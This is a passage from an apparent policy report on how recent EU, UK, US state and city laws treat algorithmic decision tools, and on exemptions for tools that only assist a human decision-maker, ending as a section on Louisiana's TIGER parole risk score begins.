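| Errors corrected | 0 | 200 | 120 |
| New errors introduced | 0 | 285 | 21 |
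| Errors remaining | 500 | 585 | 401 |

The reviewers are equally skilled in both systems. Reviewing every decision makes the results worse because so many of the decisions are already correct, while reviewing only the 1,000 that people challenge makes the results better. This advantage depends on people with good grounds being more likely to complain, which is realistic only if they learn that a machine made the decision and can find out why. In this example, 200 people received a wrong decision and never challenged it. If they stayed silent because they were ill, poorly educated or afraid of the agency, a right to contest would leave errors uncorrected for the people least able to bear them.

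## New AI rules exempt tools that only assist a person, 2016 to 2026

In the experiments on automated advice, people who were free to reject a program's suggestion often followed it even when it was wrong. Yet several recent laws regulate a tool less, or not at all, if a person makes the final decision. Lawmakers who distrust a tool can still support this exemption if they expect a doctor, manager or caseworker to catch its mistakes.

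The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the most detailed exemption of this kind. Its Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI, such as recruiting staff, scoring borrowers and deciding who receives public benefits. A system intended for one of these uses is normally "high-risk", and the company that develops it (the "provider") must manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. Article 6(3) frees the provider from these duties if the system plays only a limited part in the decision.

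### How the exemption entered the AI Act

The European Commission's first draft, of April 2021, had no such exemption. It classed every system intended for a listed use as high-risk, however small the system's part in the decision. This rule was easy to apply, but a program that only translated benefit applications could have faced the same duties as one that refused them. A benefits office might reasonably have decided not to use the translation program, which would have disadvantaged applicants who needed it.

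The governments of the member states, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, added an exemption in 2022. A listed system would not count as high-risk if its output was "purely accessory" to the decision and therefore unlikely to lead to a significant risk. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) states that the exemption was meant to avoid covering systems that were unlikely to cause serious violations of fundamental rights or other significant risks, and does not suggest that such systems are objective.

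In a draft from the Council of the EU, the governments left the meaning of "purely accessory" to the Commission, which would have had a year from the Act's entry into force to specify when the term applied. BusinessEurope, which represents employers' federations, complained that companies could not invest with certainty while they waited, and that the list of high-risk uses was too broad. A more serious problem was that a credit score can be formally accessory to a bank's decision and still determine the outcome of nearly every application, as SCHUFA's scores did.

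In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed a test based on possible harm instead of the tool's place in the decision. A listed system would have been high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have had to notify a national authority, which would then have had three months to object.

By September 2023 the negotiators were working to combine the two approaches, as described in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Listed systems would be high-risk by default, but providers could assess their own systems against three criteria for exemption. They would have to keep a record of the assessment and register the system, and authorities could make random checks. The negotiators still disagreed about the criteria, which Parliament wanted to loosen to give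 providers more freedom in classifying their systems. More than a hundred civil society organisations had asked them to drop the exemption because it let companies decide whether the rules applied to them.

The final Act has four conditions, and a provider needs to meet only one. The system must be intended to:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
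- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances, reliability or behaviour.

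These drafting documents justify the exemption on grounds of proportionality, legal certainty and cost. Business groups lobbied over the scope of the rules, but the Council had independent grounds for narrowing it, because regulating harmless software protects nobody. None of the documents presents AI as neutral. The profiling rule suggests distrust, because it denies the exemption to systems that profile individuals.

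### A tool that ranks benefit claims

Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 claims waiting and decides 50 each working day. It buys a tool that estimates from each claim how likely the claimant is to qualify and puts the most likely first. A caseworker then reads every claim in that order and makes every decision.

The order of the list can hurt claimants, even though the tool refuses nobody and so appears only to assist. The claimant at the bottom waits 20 working days, and longer if new claims keep ranking above theirs. Someone without savings could fall behind with the rent in that time, even if the caseworker eventually approves the claim. A caseworker who knows how the list works may also expect the later claims to be weak, and read them less generously.

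Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this tool meets none of the conditions. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for is a narrow procedural task, but scoring or ranking them is not. The tool does not improve a completed human activity or meet the condition about past decisions, because the caseworker has not started. It is not preparatory either, because a preparatory tool may supply general information, such as the relevant legal provisions, but may not evaluate the particular case. The tool also profiles claimants, which would make it high-risk even if it met one of the conditions.

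The earlier drafts would have given less certain answers.

| Text | When a listed system escapes | Who decides | The ranking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | Never | Nobody needs to | High-risk |
| Council, 2022 | Its output is purely accessory and so unlikely to lead to significant risk | The provider, under rules the Commission would write | Arguable, since a caseworker decides every claim |
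| Parliament, 2023 | It poses no significant risk of harm | The provider, after notifying an authority that can object | Arguable, since it depends on how harmful delay is |
| Final Act, 2024 | It meets one of four conditions and does not profile people | The provider, who must document and register its assessment | High-risk |

A small change in the product could change whether it is exempt. A program that put claims in order of arrival would not evaluate anyone and could qualify as performing a narrow procedural task. A program that found incomplete forms and returned them to claimants could also qualify. A program that compared finished decisions with earlier ones and reported inconsistencies could meet the third condition, as long as it did not evaluate the caseworkers, which would be profiling.

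The European Commission has also tried to block some obvious ways around the rules. It says a provider cannot avoid them by requiring a person to be involved, because a person's presence does not change what the system is for. Splitting a ranking tool into several harmless-looking modules would not work either, because the Commission would assess them together. The Commission also says a provider cannot exclude high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them in its sales material. In taking these positions, the Commission trusts the human reviewer much less than the Council did in its 2022 draft.

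The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission took comments on its draft until 23 July 2026. Borak (2026), in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, reported that business groups feared the draft would classify too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose AI.

### Does article 14 contradict the exemption?

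Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. The article also names automation bias and requires that these people be able to "remain aware" of it, particularly when a system provides information or recommendations for a person's decision.

The Commission had already warned in its 2021 draft that assistive tools were a particular source of automation bias, so the negotiators who later exempted some of these tools were working on a text that contained this warning.

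Articles 6(3) and 14 can be reconciled in principle. Article 6(3) exempts a system only if it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision, and over-reliance on such a system does little harm. A duplicate detector, for example, does not need a trained overseer who can resist its suggestions. On this reading, the legislature applied Article 14's safeguard where it was needed, to tools whose output can sway someone.

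The provider classifies the system before selling it, based on its intended use, but the system's actual influence depends on how the customer's staff later use it. Automation bias is one way a tool intended as a minor aid comes to determine the result. The provider may therefore claim the exemption in good faith and be wrong, leaving the customer's office without the article 14 protections it needs.

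The Commission's examples on health benefits show where this could happen. A program that summarises medical reports for a caseworker is exempt because it only condenses existing information and the caseworker must review the relevant parts of the reports before deciding. But an office buys such a program to save reading time, and caseworkers who still read the reports in full gain little from the summaries. If caseworkers read only the summaries, the Commission's reason for the exemption no longer holds, and the provider may never find out.

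A summary can also mislead without containing a false statement. Suppose a report describes a claimant who can walk 200 metres on most days but cannot leave bed after treatment, which happens every other week. A summary that mentions only the 200 metres is accurate but could still lead to the claimant being refused the benefit. The caseworker has no warning that something is missing, and so may make an error of omission like those in Skitka's flight simulator. The Commission is stricter about a chatbot that answers legal questions about a particular claim. It treats the chatbot as high-risk because the answers influence the caseworker, but the choice of facts in a summary can influence a caseworker just as much.

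Some of its other examples are more convincing. It would exempt a program that transcribes and summarises a conversation with an applicant if the caseworker was present and can check the summary. The caseworker remembers what the applicant said without relying on the program, as Allegheny County's hotline workers remembered what their callers said. It would not exempt a program that flags sickness-benefit claims for possible fraud, even though a person investigates every flag, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment.

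The articles are therefore consistent for most of the tools in the Commission's examples, but not for those whose exemption depends on a person checking the output. A better test for those tools would require evidence that caseworkers check it. The EU's Court of Justice came closer to this in *SCHUFA*, when it asked how strongly lenders relied on the score in practice. National authorities need a reason to investigate a system before they can reclassify it under the AI Act and fine a provider who misclassified it to avoid the rules.

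Even where article 14 applies, it may achieve less than its wording suggests, since training about automation bias only partly protected Skitka's participants.

### What the EU changed in 2026

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators said that technical standards were late, member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities, and compliance was costing more than expected.

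The European standards bodies missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. By then they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. A company can comply without a standard, but it then has to work out for itself what requirements such as adequate human oversight involve.

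The delay could be longer for high-risk systems already in service when the rules begin to apply, because the rules cover them only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the office with 1,000 claims starts using its ranking tool in November 2027 and doesn't change the design, it could have almost three years before it has to meet the requirements. A private lender whose scoring system stayed the same would have no final deadline.

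Legislators also reduced what the public can learn about exempted systems. The original Act required a provider who claimed the exemption to register the system in an EU database. In November 2025, the Commission proposed abolishing this duty. The EU's data protection authorities objected that this would give providers more incentive to claim the exemption without justification. The final amendment kept registration but shortened the form. Providers no longer have to summarise why they consider the system exempt or list the countries where it is available.

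A provider must still state which of the four conditions it relies on, and must keep its full assessment available to any authority that asks. But a claimants' organisation checking the database would now see that a company considers its program "preparatory", but not why. It would also have more trouble finding out whether its own country's benefits agency might be using the program. The legislators said they wanted to reduce costs and make registration more proportionate. A short summary cannot cost much to write once the full assessment exists, so the saving seems small compared with the information outsiders lose.

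The amendment weakened another safeguard that covers exempted tools. Since February 2025, all providers and users of AI had been required to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The legislators cited the burden on small companies. The original requirement was the main duty in the AI Act that might have led to some training about over-reliance for a caseworker using an exempt summariser.

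### Software that advises doctors

The United States exempted some assistive medical software eight years before the AI Act. Software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress removed some clinical decision support software from that category. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

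1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not "rely primarily" on it.

For example, a program might warn a doctor that two drugs interact badly and link to the studies behind the warning. The doctor can read the studies and decide that the risk is acceptable for this patient. A program that gave the same warning without reasons would not qualify for the exemption.

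The fourth condition is stricter than a rule that a doctor must sign the prescription, because it requires the developer to give the doctor the information needed to disagree with the tool. Its weakness is that it assumes professionals who can check the reasons will do so, which the experiment with Dutch police officers gives some reason to doubt.

The FDA addressed this problem in guidance issued in September 2022. The agency said automation bias is more likely when software offers a single answer instead of a list of options, or when the user has to act too quickly to consider anything else. It therefore read the exemption as excluding software that gave a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction, or that supported urgent decisions. A program that warned a nurse that a patient was about to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, would remain a medical device even if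 it displayed the reasons for the warning.

The FDA used research on automation bias to narrow an exemption that relied on human judgment. In February 2023, a coalition of software companies petitioned the agency to withdraw the guidance, arguing that it added restrictions Congress never enacted. They had a point, since the Cures Act does not mention urgency or require a list of options. The FDA would answer that a doctor with thirty seconds to act cannot independently review the basis for a recommendation, which is a fair reading of the fourth condition. That condition gives less support to the rule against single answers, because a doctor with enough time can examine the basis for one recommendation as well as for five.

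In January 2026 the FDA revised the guidance and dropped much of that rule. It said it would not enforce the device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. It still excluded software for urgent decisions from the exemption, reasoning that the professional would not have time to review the basis for the advice. That part of the 2022 reasoning has better support in the statute than the part the FDA dropped.

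The revised policy still has a drawback. The developer has to judge that only one option is appropriate, and a doctor who sees a single option isn't reminded that others exist, which makes a mistake by the developer harder to notice. But listing four unsuitable treatments beside a suitable one would waste the doctor's time and could cause other errors.

Supporters of the Cures Act argued mainly that unnecessary regulation slowed innovation. The news outlet STAT reported in 2017 that IBM, which was then selling its Watson system to hospitals, had lobbied for the software exemption. The FDA also presented its 2026 revision as a way to reduce regulation and encourage new products. These arguments concern cost and delay, while the wording of the exemption expresses confidence in doctors and would make little sense if Congress had thought the software needed no checking.

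### New York City's hiring law

Distrust of hiring software led New York City to pass Local Law 144 of 2021. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex and for each racial or ethnic group:

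impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish that ratio and keep using the tool, although the figure may help a rejected candidate bring a discrimination claim under other laws.

The city council applied the law to tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion in employment decisions. In rules issued in April 2023, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection limited the phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Most people would probably say that a score also substantially assists a manager who considers it seriously.

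The law can miss software that largely determines a decision. Suppose an employer ranks candidates by a total in which an interview counts for 45%, a software score for 40% and experience for 15%, each marked out of ten. The interview has the greatest weight, so the law does not apply. But if the interviewers give everyone seven or eight, while the software's scores range from one to ten, the interview can separate two candidates by at most 0.45 points (0.45 × 1) and the software by up to 3.6 (0.40 × 9). The software then largely determines the ranking, although its official weight is lower. The law is even harder to apply when a manager has no formula and considers the score along with everything else.

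Wright, Muenster and colleagues studied the result in *Null Compliance* (2024). Their 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports, covering fewer than 5% of the employers, and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not say how many of the other employers had broken the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that theirs did not assist substantially enough to count. Employers make that judgment themselves and do not have to explain it.

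The state comptroller later found that enforcement was also weak. For a December 2025 report, the comptroller's auditors re-examined 32 companies that the city department had reviewed. The department had identified one case of non-compliance, and the auditors identified at least 17 possible ones. The narrow definition made enforcement harder, because an inspector cannot tell from a missing audit whether a company has broken the law or its tool falls outside the definition.

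During the rulemaking, employers and software companies asked for a definition they could apply predictably and without auditing every program they used. Civil rights groups warned that the proposed wording would exclude most tools in which a person had some role. The department's choice fits the employers' concerns about cost and workability, and the department did not defend it by saying that hiring software was neutral. Companies that sell such software may well advertise it as neutral, but the city council passed the law because it did not accept that claim without a test.

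### California and Colorado

The California Privacy Protection Agency made the same kind of change more openly over several years of drafting rules on automated decisions about jobs, housing, education, health care and finance. Its earlier drafts covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, for example by producing a score that a manager used as a key factor. The final rules, which the state approved in September 2025, cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Businesses that use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to start telling people about it and, with some exceptions, letting them opt out.

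California's rules do not apply to a business if a person involved in the decision knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A clerk who signs off on 500 refusals without opening the files would not meet the review requirement. European data protection authorities use a similar test to decide whether a decision is "solely" automated.

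The requirements cover what the reviewer knows and does, but not how much the machine determines the result. A trained manager who studies every file and still follows the software in 99 cases out of 100 would satisfy them. That may be proper if the software is usually right. But applicants get neither a notice nor a chance to opt out if it discriminates, and the professionals in the European hiring and lending experiment show that even a conscientious reviewer may miss the discrimination.

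The agency's record is mostly about money. An economic assessment put the direct cost of the whole package, including cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, at about $3.5 billion for businesses in the first year. Business groups campaigned against the draft, and Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the agency in April 2025 urging it to avoid excessive costs and unintended effects. Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who had led the campaign for California's privacy law, thought the draft definition was broad enough to cover ordinary software. The board narrowed it soon afterwards, and the main arguments for the change did not depend on whether automated decisions were accurate or fair.

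In the same year, another California agency, the Civil Rights Council, did include assistive tools. Its rules on employment discrimination, in force since October 2025, cover any computational process that makes a decision or *facilitates* a human one. The rules mostly explain how existing discrimination law applies to software, so including assistive tools did not impose a new system of notices and opt-outs. That may be why the broader definition was easier to adopt.

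The differences matter to a job applicant when the employer uses a program to score CVs. Suppose a trained manager reads the score with the rest of the file, gives more weight to the interview and is free to ignore the software.

| Rules | Do they cover the tool? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules (from December 2027) | Yes | The tool evaluates individual applicants, which is profiling |
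| New York City, Local Law 144 | No | The interview counts for more than the score |
| California, privacy rules | No | A trained person reviews the file and can change the result |
| California, employment discrimination rules | Yes | The tool facilitates a human decision |

In May 2026, Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law before it had taken effect. The new, narrower law applies from January 2027 to technology that materially influences important decisions about people.

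## Britain and the EU reopen the limits on automated decisions, 2021 to 2026

Britain and the EU have both reconsidered article 22 of the GDPR, which prohibits solely automated decisions with serious effects unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Britain kept this rule when it left the EU, but has since replaced it with a general permission for most automated decisions. The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, and the member states have undone part of it.

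### A British taskforce proposes to remove article 22

In early 2021 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked three Conservative MPs led by Iain Duncan Smith to look for rules that Britain could change now that it had left the EU. In June their Taskforce on Innovation, Growth and Regulatory Reform recommended removing article 22. It objected mainly to the cost, because an organisation that automates a routine process must also keep a manual one running for people who want a person to decide. It thought this often made automation impractical. If ministers found removal too radical, the taskforce wanted them at least to permit automated decisions and drop human review of them.

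The taskforce defended this proposal by pointing out that article 22 does not apply when a person properly reviews an algorithm's output, even though the output may still be wrong, biased or impossible to explain. Its argument did not depend on algorithms being neutral. The taskforce wanted to replace the article with a test of whether the profiling served a legitimate or public interest. Ben Green also doubts that having a human reviewer makes a decision sound, but he would require an agency to prove that its tool works before using it. Under the taskforce's proposal, organisations would have applied the general test themselves, with guidance from the regulator, which is a much weaker check than article 22.

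The government consulted the public on the idea in September 2021, in *Data: a new direction*. It expected automated decisions to become far more common, and suggested that keeping enough people available to review them might in future be neither practicable nor proportionate. The government also treated bias in AI as a real problem, and proposed making it easier for developers to use sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity, to detect and correct it. Someone who thought machines were neutral would have had no reason to propose this. But it is possible to think a machine is biased and still prefer it to a person, because its bias is easier to measure.

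Most people who responded on this point opposed removing article 22, and in June 2022 the government gave up the idea. It said it would instead recast the article as a right to specific safeguards. The bill containing this change lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. The new Labour government then included a very similar change in its own bill, so the policy cannot have depended only on Conservative enthusiasm for deregulating after Brexit.

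### What the 2025 Act permits

The Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025. Its provisions on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, as Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, reports. They replaced article 22 in Britain's version of the GDPR with four new articles:

- Article 22A defines the decisions covered. They are significant decisions, meaning ones with legal or similarly serious effects, in which there is no "meaningful human involvement".
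- Article 22B restricts such decisions when they use sensitive data. The organisation needs the person's explicit consent, or else a substantial public interest together with a contract or law that calls for the decision.
- Article 22C sets the safeguards. The organisation must give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
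- Article 22D lets a minister add detail through regulations that Parliament has to approve.

Suppose a letting agency's software rejects an applicant for a flat because of her income and payment history. Under the old rule, the agency needed one of the three exceptions. It now needs only a lawful basis for using her data, as it would for any other use, and its legitimate interest in finding reliable tenants may be enough. If the software also used her medical records, article 22B would apply, and the agency would probably need her explicit consent.

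This line depends on how sensitive the data is, not on how much harm the decision does. Losing a flat is as serious for someone the software rejected over late payments as for someone it rejected over a medical record. Software can also pick up the effects of an illness from a gap in earnings without seeing a medical record.

The safeguards may achieve more than the loss of the general prohibition suggests. Article 22C requires organisations to tell people about the decision, which helps them ask for a review, and review on request can work better than routine review. But an organisation can act on the decision at once. For example, if a letting agency wrongly rejects a tenant and takes a week to admit the mistake, someone else may already have the flat.

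Police forces have parallel rules, except that they can withhold the safeguards when necessary for reasons such as protecting an investigation. Someone must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable. The law requires this review even if nobody requests it, since the person affected may not know there is anything to challenge.

### Who decides whether a person was really involved?

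The new British articles do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, so an organisation can still fall outside them when a clerk confirms a program's refusals. The Act gives little guidance on what counts as meaningful involvement, but it requires anyone judging the question to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. A credit score that leaves the clerk almost nothing to decide therefore counts against the lender, much as it would under the *SCHUFA* judgment.

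Most of the detail comes from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. Under its AI guidance, issued before the Act, reviewers should actively check a system's recommendation, weigh it against other factors and have the authority to go against it. Like California's test, these criteria cover what reviewers do and could miss discrimination that reviewers fail to notice. The office announced in June 2025 that it would revise its guidance on automated decisions and then develop a statutory code of practice.

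Article 22D also lets a minister specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. A government could rule that confirming refusals without reading the files does not count. It could also declare that a favoured system has meaningful human involvement, which would remove the safeguards from everyone whose case that system handles. Parliament would have to approve either regulation, but it cannot amend them and very rarely rejects them.

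Ministers promoted the Act mainly on economic grounds. They estimated that it would add £10 billion to the economy over ten years, but that figure also covers measures such as digital identity checks and a map of underground pipes and cables. The estimate does not compare the accuracy of automated and human decisions.

Britain had a reason not to go further, because businesses can send personal data freely from the EU to Britain only while the European Commission considers British protection adequate. The Commission renewed that finding in December 2025, six months after the Act became law. It evidently did not consider a general prohibition on automated decisions essential, and it had just proposed loosening the EU's own rule.

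### The Commission's Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity. It is separate from the amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) gives the new wording for article 22. The Commission proposed replacing the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a rule that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three existing exceptions applied.

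This rewording alone would not have allowed any new decision, because "prohibited unless" and "permitted only if" have the same result when the conditions are the same. It could still influence judges, who tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and it would have removed the statement that individuals hold a right. The EU's data protection authorities had treated the article as a prohibition since their 2017 guidelines, and the Court of Justice had adopted that reading in *SCHUFA*. According to Rijo, the Commission was trying to change it.

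The other change had more practical effect. The Commission added that a decision could be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". According to the accompanying recital, a company could automate a decision even if a person could also have made it. If several automated methods worked equally well, the company should choose the least intrusive.

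### When is a machine necessary?

If it takes ten minutes to read a job application, an employer can read 40 in less than seven hours, but 40,000 would take about 6,700 hours, or roughly four years of one person's work.

The authorities' guidelines would treat these employers differently. The authorities accept that automation can be necessary when a business has tens of thousands of applications and may find it practically impossible to draw up a shortlist without it. An employer with 40 applications could hardly make that claim. The Court of Justice has been strict about a neighbouring provision of the GDPR, which lets companies use data where necessary for a contract. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that the use must be objectively indispensable, with no workable and less intrusive alternative.

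Companies therefore had reason to want a clearer law. A company with enough staff could have people make almost any decision that a program makes. If that alone made automation unnecessary, the contract exception would be nearly useless, and an online lender that promises an answer within a minute could not rely on it. Mistakes about article 22 can also be expensive. Rijo links the article to a fine of €825 million against Uber.

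The Commission's wording would have solved this problem but gone too far. It required companies to compare automated methods with one another, but not with a human decision. An employer with 40 applications could have argued that its software was the least intrusive available, even if a manager had time to read them all. A narrower amendment could have asked whether a human decision was workable in the time and at the cost that the contract reasonably allowed. That would have let the online lender and the employer with 40,000 applications automate their decisions, while still requiring the small employer to have a person decide.

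### Objections from both sides

*The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of European digital rights organisations, describes article 22 as one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions and the Commission's proposal as an attempt to weaken it. Trade unions and consumer organisations also attacked the whole package. Agence Europe's *General Data Protection Regulation European ministers discuss way forward for simplified application* reports that most member states refused to reopen the GDPR, although they would consider specific adjustments that met practical needs.

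The EU's data protection authorities adopted a joint opinion on the package in February 2026. They objected most strongly to another proposal, which would have narrowed the definition of personal data and so removed some information from the GDPR's scope. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, said any change to the GDPR had to "actually clarify obligations" while keeping a high level of protection. The clause about contracts does better on clarity than on protection, because it would have clarified what companies could do by allowing them to do more.

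Business groups replied that the member states were removing the simplification that Europe needed. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, complains that the package has taken a step in entirely the wrong direction. FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (June 2026) asks governments to take more time, arguing that speed "must not come at the expense of EU competitiveness". Both complaints concern the whole package, of which article 22 is a small part.

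### The member states restore the prohibition

The Council produced its first compromise draft on 20 February 2026. EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the Commission's changes to the structure of article 22 in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

The second draft followed in April. According to the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026), several governments had asked for a version that kept "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions" and the article's character as a right. The draft did this, but recital 38 kept the Commission's point that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

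A third draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, now opened Recital 38 by restating that people have a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, except under specific conditions. The recital then repeated the clarification about contracts.

| Rule | Starting point | Can a company automate a contract decision that a person could take? |
|---|---|---|
| EU article 22, in force | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Only if automation is "necessary", which the authorities read narrowly |
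| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Permitted only under the same three conditions | Yes if "necessary", and the article itself states that a human alternative does not rule this out |
| Council drafts, April and May 2026 | Prohibited, with limited exceptions | Yes if "necessary", and recital 38 states that a human alternative does not rule this out |
| Britain, since February 2026 | Permitted with safeguards, unless special restrictions apply | Yes, without showing that it is necessary |

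Moving a sentence from an article to a recital weakens it, because a recital can guide a court's interpretation but does not bind like an article. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) makes this point in criticising the Council for moving much of the reform into recitals and guidance. The Court of Justice could treat recital 38 as settling what "necessary" means in article 22, or it could hold that the word keeps the strict sense it had in the Meta case, because a recital cannot override an article. Companies that want certainty would have to wait for a judgment, perhaps for years.

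Although the compromise restores the prohibition, it also makes automation easier for companies to justify. An online lender would still have to show that automation was necessary, but a customer could no longer win just by showing that a loan officer was available. The recital does not explain what else would make automation unnecessary. Regulators would probably consider the number of applications and how quickly customers need an answer, as the guidelines already do for recruitment.

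*Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the Czech technology association AAVIT, reports that the Council dropped an end-of-June vote on the full package after Germany and seven other states asked for more time. The governments settled their position on 21 October. *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The German objections that Rudl describes concerned cookies and the lack of an impact assessment.

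White lists the main amendments in the October position, including new rules on pseudonymised data and on using sensitive data for AI, and mentions no change to article 22. This is consistent with the governments keeping their spring compromise on the article. The European Parliament has not yet agreed its position, and Rudl expects it to do so in February 2027. Parliament and the governments can start negotiating only after that, so the 2016 text of article 22 remains in force in the EU.

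### Finding out that a machine decided

Another part of the Omnibus could affect automated decisions as much as the dispute over article 22 does. As Rijo notes, people usually discover that a machine decided their case when they ask the organisation for their data. The Commission proposed letting organisations refuse such a request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data".

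A driver might have asked for his data after a platform's fraud software closed his account, to show an employment tribunal that no person had looked at his case. Because his purpose was to get his work back, the platform could have argued that he was abusing the right of access. He might then have been unable to prove that article 22 applied, however strong its wording. In *Digitaler Omnibus*, Turki (2026) reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the Commission's package would weaken workers' data rights. Turki also notes that Uber drivers had used access requests to defend their rights at work.

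The Council's drafts replaced this test with one that requires the organisation to demonstrate abusive intention. Their examples include someone who offers to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. The draft of 21 May also mentions people who exercise the right intending to adversely affect a judicial procedure. A platform might try to use that phrase against a driver who is suing it, although gathering evidence for a claim is not an attempt to harm the proceedings.

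The drafts were more protective about what organisations must tell people without being asked. The Commission proposed excusing small businesses, such as a craftsman with a few clients, from giving customers information they probably already have. The exemption did not cover businesses that make automated decisions under article 22, evidently because customers are unlikely to guess that a machine will decide. The February draft kept this part of the proposal.

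### The reasons governments gave

The arguments in both the British and the European records are mainly about competitiveness and cost. The Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026), a note to the member states' ambassadors, lists the Commission's aims as lowering compliance costs, reducing procedural burdens and improving competitiveness while preserving existing protections. Announcing the October agreement, the Irish minister Thomas Byrne promised that the measures would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". Recital 38 refers to legal certainty. None of these statements includes a claim that a machine decides more fairly than a person.

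It is harder to tell whether such a belief influenced people who did not state it. In 1992 the Commission warned that a computer's result looks objective and that people may give it too much weight. In its 2025 recital, the Commission gave no such warning and treated a person and a program as interchangeable ways of reaching the same decision. The officials who wrote the recital may have trusted machines, or they may have had no view on machines and written it because companies had told them that the word "necessary" was unclear. The Commission also kept the right to human intervention after the decision, which would serve little purpose if it thought automated decisions were reliably correct.

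The Commission did not produce an impact assessment for the package. An assessment would normally have compared the savings from automation with the harm to people whom a program wrongly refused, and it might have shown what the Commission assumed about errors. Many governments complained that there was no assessment, particularly for changes to the GDPR that could affect fundamental rights. They objected to the missing evidence, not to faith in algorithms. According to its April note, the Council restored the prohibition because several governments had asked for it. It did not do so because someone had shown that automated contract decisions go wrong more often than human ones.

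## Louisiana and Australia bind officials to an algorithm's result, 2024 to 2026

Under the British and European rules, a person who intervenes after an automated decision can change the result. Louisiana has removed that power for prisoners who want parole, and Australia has removed it for older people who need care at home. Louisiana's parole board may no longer hear a prisoner's case unless a computer program rates him low-risk. In Australia, an assessor interviews an older person about their needs, and a program uses the answers to compute a level of home-care funding. An assessor who thinks the level is wrong must still accept it.

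### A rehabilitation tool in Louisiana

Louisiana's risk score is called TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) developed it with $1.75 million in federal money, as part of an initiative begun in 2014 to help states reduce their prison populations. ProPublica and Verite News investigated the score in 2025. Keith Nordyke, a lawyer who helped create it, told ProPublica that the whole purpose was "to slow down the revolving door". Prisons were meant to concentrate counselling, therapy and job training on the people most likely to reoffend, so a high score would bring a prisoner more help.

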